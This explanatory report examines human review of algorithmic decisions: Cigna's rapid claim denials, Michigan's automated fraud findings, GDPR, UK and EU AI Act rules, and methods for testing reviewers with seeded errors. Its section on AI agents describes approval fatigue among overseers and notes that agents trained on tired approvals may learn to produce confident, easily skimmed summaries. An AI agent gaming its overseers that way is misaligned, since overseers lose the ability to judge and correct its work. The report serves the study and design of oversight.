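An office that can do only 400 careful reviews should choose those cases by a deferral rule and state openly that the algorithm decides the rest. Otherwise the unreviewed cases will be whichever ones arrive when reviewers are tired or behind. The six-minute estimate should come from timing staff on real files, including difficult ones.

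### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses software called PxDx to compare the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is on an approved list, Cigna pays the claim automatically. Otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on the company's staff.

In March 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had used this process to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one recalled that 50 took about ten seconds. Each month the doctors received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

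300,000 denials take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, or the full-time work of about 100 doctors for two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

Nick van Terheyden's claim shows what a reviewer might have noticed by reading the file. He had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a vitamin D test, which confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test itself had revealed the deficiency. An outside reviewer eventually decided that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Few patients get that far, and Cigna estimated that only 5 percent would appeal a PxDx denial.

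Cigna calls the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, checks claims after patients have been treated, and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company also says that a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim and receives no more than 50 at a time.

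The 94 percent figure is compatible with ProPublica's count, since 300,000 is 6 percent of five million, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the other 6 percent. ProPublica's records show how fast the denials were made, not how many were wrong. Many may have been correct under Cigna's policies. If so, they were correct because of the software, since a doctor can't check a medical judgment in 1.2 seconds.

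Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California narrowed the case in March 2025 in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The court found no genuine dispute that insurance claims from three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx, and dismissed all six plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits. It let the other three argue that Cigna had broken a promise in its health plans that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that this promise could not mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

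At that stage the court had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so it made no finding about how the doctors worked. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm. By August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties proposed a March 2027 deadline for their arguments over whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027.

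### Michigan's fraud findings with and without staff

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS issued many fraud findings with no human decision, and the agency later rechecked them. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) gives the count for these automated findings. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives an interim count for findings in which staff had some part.

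| Who made the fraud finding | Rechecked | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 48% |

The comparison does not establish that staff prevented about half of the errors, because cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Government Technology reports that the automated findings included cases dating back to 2007, and that old cases were harder to handle, partly because their data came from an earlier system. "Some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a clerical step. The agency had also rechecked only about half of the 28,000 cases in that group so far.

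The counts also leave out every suspicion that staff dismissed before it became a fraud finding. Suppose 93 percent of the computer's suspicions were wrong in both groups. Of every 1,000, 930 would be wrong and 70 right. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 48 percent while keeping all the right ones, staff would have had to dismiss about 93 percent of the wrong suspicions and none of the right ones. Reviewers in the experiments on over-trust did far worse than that, so the suspicions that reached staff were probably more often right to begin with.

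The staff figure is alarming even without a comparison, because nearly half of the rechecked findings were wrong even though a person had been involved. In 72 percent of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for seven weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining six weeks of the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, her $7,000 comes to $538 a week, so she seems to have been working while claiming benefits, a mistake that anyone who obtained her weekly pay records could have corrected.

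WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 penalties, but it does not separate the two groups, so these later totals do not answer the question. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Dale (2023), the agency's director, wrote that the agency had since begun replacing the software with a $78 million system.

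### Why agreeing is the safer choice

Overriding an algorithm often requires a written reason or a manager's approval, while accepting its output requires neither. In the benefits office, documenting an override takes 12 minutes, so a reviewer with a daily target falls two ordinary cases behind each time. Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who must file a report after an override may not override if they think they lack a good explanation.

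Blame can discourage disagreement too. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation can say that the system advised it, while one who overrides a right recommendation has only their own judgment to point to. Let A be the blame for wrongly accepting, B the blame for wrongly overriding, and p the chance that the recommendation is wrong. A reviewer who cares only about avoiding blame will override when

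p × A > (1 − p) × B

If wrongly overriding a recommendation is four times as bad for the reviewer as wrongly following one, the reviewer has to be more than 80 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong before overriding it. An organisation that considers the two errors equally harmful would want an override whenever the reviewer is more than 50 percent sure, but it would never hear about doubts between 50 and 80 percent.

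Fear of blame doesn't always lead reviewers to follow the algorithm. Judges facing re-election more often followed recommendations to detain, presumably because voters are more likely to notice a crime by someone the judge released than a needless detention. Some reviewers also override too much. Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who deliberately reverse outputs to feel needed.

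Written reasons for overrides help an organisation find patterns in the algorithm's errors, so it should keep some of this paperwork. To make accepting and overriding a recommendation more equal in effort, it could also ask for a short reason for a random share of acceptances and allow for the time overrides take when setting daily targets. Extra approval makes sense for the more dangerous decision, whether or not the algorithm recommends it. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged report of child abuse or neglect, which made it harder to leave a child at risk but also harder to correct a false flag.

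When a decision to override or accept the algorithm's output goes wrong, managers should judge it by what the reviewer could have known at the time. If an inquiry examines only the overrides, staff will soon learn that accepting the output is safer for them.

### When the reviewer takes the blame for the system

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame when it fails. She called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but here the human protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, add that blaming the person can keep a faulty system in use.

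One classification sorts human review arrangements by how much the person's answers can change the result. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it. In "endpoint action", the person makes one choice at the end, and in "involved interaction", the person's answers shape the work at several points. A route planner, for example, might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or ask a series of questions while it plans. A question counts only if different answers can lead to different results, so adding buttons doesn't by itself give the person more control.

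Chiodo and colleagues also divide failures into five categories, only one of which concerns the person. They apply the categories to a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and to the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris.

| Source of failure | Uber test car | Notre-Dame fire alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Failed to recognise a pedestrian crossing the road | None identified |
| Workflow | First warning came 0.2 seconds before impact | A guard had to confirm the fire, a six-minute trip |
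| Interface and training | Operator could look at a phone unchecked | Message did not give the exact location |
| Person | Looked down for the last six seconds | Employee called his manager, not the fire brigade |
| Outside pressures | Poor safety culture | Alarms in France do not call the brigade automatically |

The employee at Notre-Dame was working alone on his third day in the job. The guard went to the wrong attic, and the fire brigade was called more than 30 minutes after the first alarm. In the Uber case, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her for most of that time. The operator was still held criminally liable, while the company was not.

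The Uber operator was partly to blame, since someone watching the road might have braked in time. But the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, leaving the operator with nothing to do. Sterz and colleagues use a similar job, supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, as an example of work so dull that a normal person's attention will drift. Uber could have foreseen the lapse and designed the job differently. Sterz and colleagues also argue that people are morally responsible only if they have enough power, knowledge and self-control, and a warning 0.2 seconds before a crash gives them almost no power to prevent it.

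Developers may not see such failures as theirs. One of the researchers advised more than 25 AI startups between 2020 and 2022, and repeatedly heard that a problem "would be human error" and therefore not the company's responsibility. Overseers may also feel their lack of control. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

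Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the person more chances to notice a problem. However, they acknowledge that after many exchanges it becomes hard to tell whose contribution caused the harm. An employer could reduce the risk of scapegoating by recording, for each case, what the reviewer could see, how long they had and which actions they could take. An inquiry could then check whether a reasonable person in that position would have caught the error.

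### AI agents and the volume of approvals

AI agents are programs that carry out several steps towards a goal, such as editing files or making payments, and may ask a person for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these agents produce more material than anyone can properly review. Besides the result, the overseer may have to follow the agent's plan, written reasoning, choice of tools and exchanges with other agents.

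If an employee oversees five agents and each asks for approval every two minutes, the employee gets 150 requests an hour and has at most 24 seconds for each. This will likely lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

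The proposed remedies address all four of the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues.

| Condition | Strain from agents | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An early mistake affects many later steps | Hold consequential actions until someone verifies them |
| Epistemic access | Details arrive faster than people can read | Group related actions, and automate checks that need no judgment |
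| Self-control | Long sessions of repeated approvals | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer also wants the task finished | Separate the two roles, and drop targets for volume |

Limiting which actions need approval saves the most time in the example. If 130 of the 150 requests are for steps that are easy to undo, such as editing a file that has a backup, the employee could let those through and spend three minutes on each of the other 20. This depends on sorting the actions correctly, because nobody will review a harmful step that the rules classify as harmless.

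Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, so they keep the skills to judge it. Managers could watch for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or plant errors to see whether overseers notice them. The researchers warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, an overseer who knows that very short reviews look bad can leave the window open for a minute before approving.

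Poor approvals can also affect later versions of the agent. If developers use approvals as a sign of success in training, tired overseers will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, and the next version may produce more of them. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to check approvals against an independent measure of review quality before training on them.

The paper's remedies combine earlier research with some new proposals, and were not tested together on people overseeing agents. One of them, recording a judgment before seeing the output, brought no overall benefit in the heart-sound experiment. Breaks, rotation and separate roles don't rely on tired people noticing that they are tired, but they cost money. If the employee needs a ten-minute break every hour, 20 careful reviews of three minutes each no longer fit, and the employer has to run fewer agents or pay for a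 second overseer.

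## What the law requires of human review

Careful review is expensive, so an employer may choose faster approvals over a second overseer. In some places the law limits that choice. European data protection law restricts important decisions made without real human consideration, and the EU's AI Act will regulate how companies build and supervise high-risk systems. In the United States, California bars software from refusing medical care on its own. Critics doubt that such rules protect people, because a rule can require a reviewer without any check on whether the reviewer finds errors.

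### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and automatically rejecting an online credit application has a similarly significant one. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone.

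An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. The limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records.

An organization could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "accept". EU data protection authorities addressed this in 2017 by advising that human involvement must be meaningful. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, finds three requirements in this and similar guidance: the reviewer must be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all relevant information instead of depending on the output. A doctor who signs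 50 insurance denials in ten seconds, as a former Cigna employee described, would fail at least the third.

In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million for breaking the rule by automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud and those with low customer ratings. The authority also found that the software permanently removed some drivers whose ratings stayed low, but Uber denies ever automating permanent removals, according to a report carried by Euronext. Uber has appealed.

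The French regulator, the CNIL, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) cites a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore gives little guidance on how much intervention would have been enough.

### When a score settles the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions, not SCHUFA. Lenders couldn't explain the scores either, because they generally didn't know how SCHUFA produced them.

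The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether the person gets credit. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that the German court must decide whether national law provides a valid exception.

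After this judgment, a company that sells scores can't avoid Article 22 just because a customer's employee makes the final decision. Whether the article applies depends on how much the score influences that decision. That influence is hard to measure by counting how often people follow the score. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 2 percent of cases. Reviewers who correct every error and never reverse a right answer will agree with it 98 percent of the time, but so will reviewers who read nothing and override 2 percent of cases at random.

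Green points out that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that decisions are in effect automated. An employer who worries about this could ask reviewers for more overrides, which might make decisions worse. Records of what reviewers opened, how long they took and how their overrides turned out would be better evidence than the rate of agreement.

In February 2025 the same court ruled that organisations must explain to people the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision, and must take any claim of trade secrecy to a court or regulator instead of refusing to answer, Rijo reports. This makes human intervention more useful, because an applicant who learns that their score included somebody else's debt can point the reviewer to the error.

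### UK law since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles. These took effect on February 5, 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*).

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Generally allowed with safeguards |
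| The same, using sensitive data such as health records | Needs an exception, plus explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest plus a contract or law |
| What the person can demand | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, a way to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision |

UK law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, if Parliament approves. The test for the intelligence services is weaker. The process need only give a person the opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, so an official who can veto it but pays little attention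 would satisfy the test.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what it expects in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision before it takes effect, while it can still change
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
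- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants a person to review every decision, and advises organisations to record how the reviewer was involved. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as review. Nor do occasional spot checks, since they leave some decisions unchecked.

Deferral can be harder to justify legally than full review, even when it prevents more errors. If a benefits office sends the 15 percent of cases with the lowest confidence to a person, the other 85 percent are solely automated by the ICO's reasoning. The office could do this lawfully in the UK if it had the required safeguards and used no sensitive data. In the EU it would need one of the exceptions, probably a national law authorising the practice. A hospital that used health records would face the stricter conditions for sensitive data in both places.

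The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions is still a draft. *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), published on November 13, describes it as forthcoming. In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system as well as the decision. It divides responsibility for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 covers how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 covers the deployer's duties.

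| | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output | Choose overseers with the necessary competence and training |
| Power | Let them disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system safely | Give them the necessary authority and support |
| Faults | Enable them to notice anomalies and unexpected performance | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend its use when necessary |

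Deployers must also make sure any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This could prevent some local failures. For example, a clinic might discover that its X-ray machine produces images unlike those the system was designed for.

The two articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access, but are vaguer about attention and incentives. Neither mentions caseloads or productivity targets, although a court could decide that "necessary support" includes enough time for review.

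Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations. But awareness may not help much, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The article also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", but it doesn't set a minimum rate for detecting errors or expressly require a test with real reviewers.

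Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to review each decision before it takes effect. A provider can comply by letting a person monitor the system and intervene. A requirement that someone consider a benefit claim before it is decided would usually come from the GDPR.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 does require human approval for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm someone's claimed identity, such as passport gates.

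Suppose each of two checkers confirms 20 percent of false matches. Both will confirm only 4 percent if their errors are unrelated, but the figure stays at 20 percent if they always make the same errors. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, because a close lookalike can fool both. The word "separately" matters because checkers would share more errors if the second could see the first one's answer.

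The second check also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 10 percent of true matches and their errors are unrelated, the pair will reject 19 percent. That increase is reasonable if a false match could lead to an arrest, but EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. The exemption could therefore remove the second check in some of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

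### The new dates

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for most listed uses, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as reported in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates:

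- **December 2, 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about public benefits.
- **August 2, 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as some medical equipment.

Systems already in use before the rules start to apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. The provider of a lender's scoring system, for example, could keep supplying the same model without meeting the new requirements. But the 2024 Act set an August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities to comply. An old system that uses a wrong feature could therefore avoid the requirements for years, while a repaired version might have to meet them.

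The 2026 regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 sets a stricter standard for people who oversee high-risk systems. The Commission can also limit Article 14's requirements for some products where other EU safety law offers equivalent protection.

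### California's rule on medical necessity

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states regulate particular decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120), which took effect on January 1, 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the patient's history and individual circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation.

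The law requires human review of the decisions most likely to harm patients. An insurer can still let software approve claims quickly while its doctors focus on possible refusals. The law also covers reviews after treatment, which is when Cigna says its PxDx software checks claims. It doesn't set a minimum time for each review, so a regulator would have to use other evidence to show that a doctor had not considered the file.

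The law also offers some protection against bad algorithms. The software must use the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on group data, and insurers must periodically review its performance. These rules would not necessarily exclude a wrong feature, since a patient's asthma, for example, is part of the patient's own history. The law doesn't cover refusals unrelated to medical necessity, and federal law largely exempts self-funded employer health plans from state insurance rules.

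### Green's case against requiring oversight

Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms and sorted them by the kind of oversight they required.

| Approach | Policies | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict solely automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | A token reviewer can be enough to avoid the rule |
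| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People often override the wrong recommendations |
| Require meaningful involvement | 7 | Washington State's facial recognition law | The term lacks a clear standard, and its usual elements rarely improve decisions |

His first argument is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Much of his evidence comes from research on over-trust and poorly chosen overrides, but he also cites police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system. The officers judged three times as many matches correct as actually were.

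Green also argues that an ineffective safeguard makes a bad algorithm easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to control them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score has a purpose only if it can change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough for that use.

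Oversight can also shift blame from the people who chose the system to those who use it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, though he had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators should have checked more carefully, but his department had chosen to give them that system.

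Green adds that even perfect reviewers could not make some algorithms acceptable. If a surveillance system violates people's rights when it works correctly, correcting its errors only makes it harder to oppose.

### Approval before use

Green would require an agency to justify an important algorithm before using it, rather than have governments remove the reviewers and let algorithms decide alone. The agency would first check that the use shouldn't be banned outright, and then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could mostly decide alone where little discretion is needed, while an unreliable one should have no role where much is needed. In the remaining cases people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit.

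If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test the two together. Researchers could start with cheap experiments on lay people, then repeat the most promising versions with the professionals who would do the work. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring overrides after launch.

The agency would then publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead invite public comments and respond to them, as they already do when making regulations.

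This would put more of the burden on the people who can reject a bad system. It would also have forced Michigan's unemployment agency to show evidence for its fraud software before accusing thousands of people. But a council vote can't reveal a wrong feature unless the agency tested for one, and an algorithm can pass every test and later fail at a new site. Green's preference for people as the default also needs more defence, because he does not demand the same proof that people decide well on their own.

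### What required review still offers

Green's claim about human ability is too broad if it means that reviewers never help. He acknowledges that Allegheny's call workers corrected many of their tool's errors. Since he wrote, the Colorado trial has found signs of less harm to children when teams combined a score with what they knew about the new report. But the later study of bail judges supports his view, since most of the judges did worse than the algorithm. These results suggest requiring review where reviewers have useful information and time to use it.

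Whatever an algorithm's average accuracy, a person who wants to contest its decision needs somebody who can listen to new facts and change the result. Michigan's agency reversed most of its automated fraud findings once it rechecked them. Green objects that a right to contest decisions puts the burden on people already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to use it. Cigna expected few appeals. These problems are a good reason to require review before a harmful decision takes effect, but not to abolish appeals.

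Dignity is another reason for human review. Green cites the philosophical argument that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics or context, and research in which people found evaluation by algorithms dehumanising. A mother at risk of losing her child may reasonably want someone to hear her explanation, even if a score predicts risk more accurately. Human review can give her that only if the reviewer reads her file.

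A legal requirement for human review also gives people something to enforce. The remaining plaintiffs against Cigna can argue that their health plans promised a decision by a medical director. Without that promise, they would have to show that the software was wrong, which is hard when the company controls most of the evidence.

### Saying what the reviewer is for

US law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person should achieve. They warn against assuming that a human and a machine will make up for each other's weaknesses. They argue that the two together form a new system with its own ways of failing, and that the law should regulate the whole system.

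They distinguish several roles a person might serve. Each would need a different legal requirement, as the examples in the last column illustrate.

| Role | Purpose | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and unusual cases | Tests of detection and false override rates |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Emergency drills and spare staff |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as an individual | A hearing with someone who has read the file |
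| Accountability | Answer for the result | Authority that matches the responsibility |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A minimum delay before action |

One person may not be able to fill all these roles, because hearing appeals requires time to talk to claimants, and checking whether an algorithm uses a wrong feature requires data on thousands of cases. If a rule requires only "human oversight", an organisation can provide the cheapest role and claim the benefits of the others.

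Naming the reviewer's role would also narrow the dispute with Green. A benefits office that employs a reviewer to hear claimants' objections should have to show that claimants get a real hearing and that the reviewer can change the decision. It need not show that the reviewer can discover a hidden fault in the algorithm, but then it can't cite the hearings as evidence that the algorithm is safe, and it has to find such faults another way.

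## Testing reviewers and watching for local failure

An organisation that relies on reviewers to catch a fault needs evidence that they catch it. Neither the rate of agreement nor the number of overrides is enough, because both also depend on how good the algorithm is. Doctors at two hospitals could each override 3 percent of recommendations but miss very different numbers of errors if one hospital's algorithm makes more of them.

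| Per 1,000 cases | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 24 | 10 |
| Right recommendations reversed | 6 | 20 |
| Total overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Errors after review | 12 | 110 |

Hospital A's doctors might catch 80 percent of a good algorithm's errors, while Hospital B's doctors catch 10 percent of a bad algorithm's errors. Neither hospital could tell from its override log which situation it is in, because the log doesn't show which accepted recommendations were wrong.

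### Planting errors with known answers

Seeded errors, cases with a known wrong output placed among real ones, let an organisation count what its reviewers miss. A hospital could run the test like this:

1. Collect closed cases in which the right decision is now clear, for example because the hospital followed the patients for 30 days.
2. Pick out those that the algorithm got wrong. If there are too few, reverse its output in some others, although an artificial error may be easier to spot than a natural one.
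3. Add a larger number of closed cases that the algorithm got right.
4. Feed all of them into the normal queue over several weeks, so that reviewers meet some of them when tired or busy.
5. Count the wrong recommendations that reviewers correct and the right ones that they reverse.

If reviewers correct 45 of 60 seeded errors, their detection rate is 75 percent. Another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different figure, so the hospital should also calculate a 95 percent confidence interval. A standard formula for a share p of n cases, with z = 1.96, is

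(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 63 to 84 percent. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many seeded errors.

The false override rate is measured on the cases where the algorithm's recommendation was right. If reviewers reverse 12 of 240 such cases, the rate is 5 percent, with an interval of about 3 to 9 percent. The detection rate is 15 times that, less than the 19 times required by the override formula when an algorithm errs in 5 percent of cases. But the intervals are so wide that the true ratio could be above or below 19.

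In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the choice regulators face between simple checklists that may not work and tests with real people that take a lot of resources.

### Building seeded errors around a suspected fault

A single detection rate can hide reviewers' weakness at catching one kind of error, just as average accuracy can hide an algorithm's poor performance at one clinic. The hospital should therefore test reviewers on the kinds of errors it worries about. For example, the 60 errors in the pneumonia test could be divided equally among three kinds.

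| Seeded error | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped blood pressure makes a sick patient look well | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| Asthma lowers the predicted risk (wrong feature) | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| One clinic measures oxygen levels while patients are breathing extra oxygen (local failure) | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53–89% |

The doctors are good at catching typing mistakes, but they miss nearly half of the errors that involve asthma. The hospital should also compare how often the clinic's errors are caught by doctors who work at the clinic and by doctors who don't. If only the clinic's own doctors recognise the problem, they should review the clinic's cases.

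*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that to help explain a miss, we ask whether the reviewer had the relevant information, noticed it and interpreted it correctly. If the screen doesn't say that the patient was on extra oxygen, training the doctors will not help. If a note said so but nobody opened it, they may need more time.

### Separating ability from readiness to override

A reviewer can raise their detection rate just by overriding more often. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach oversight through signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, and treat a wrong output as the signal.

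Suppose every output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is how bad an output has to look before the reviewer overrides it, measured from the midpoint between the averages. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas, which in this setting are

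d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false override rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(5%) is −1.64.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False override rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 75% | 5% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Dan | 90% | 15% | 2.3 | −0.1 |
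| Eva | 75% | 15% | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Dan catches more errors than Carla because he overrides the algorithm more readily, but he is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Eva is worse at this, so she may need training or better evidence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that overall accuracy can hide such differences.

How readily a reviewer should override depends on the algorithm's error rate (e) and on the harm of each mistake. The best rule is to override when the evidence is at least this many times as likely with a wrong output as with a right one:

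(1 − e)/e × (harm of a false override / harm of a missed error)

Suppose the algorithm errs in 5 percent of cases, and missing an error is as harmful as reversing a right recommendation. Carla should then override only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely if the algorithm is wrong as if it is right. She overrides when it is only about 3 times as likely, and her review leaves 60 errors per 1,000 cases, compared with 50 without review. If she waited for stronger evidence, she would catch only 46 percent of the algorithm's errors but reverse less than 1 percent of its right recommendations, leaving about 34 errors. Whether her review is harmful or useful can therefore depend on when her employer tells her to override.

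If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false override, the required figure drops to 1.9, and Carla should override slightly more often than she does now. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar model and concludes that leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

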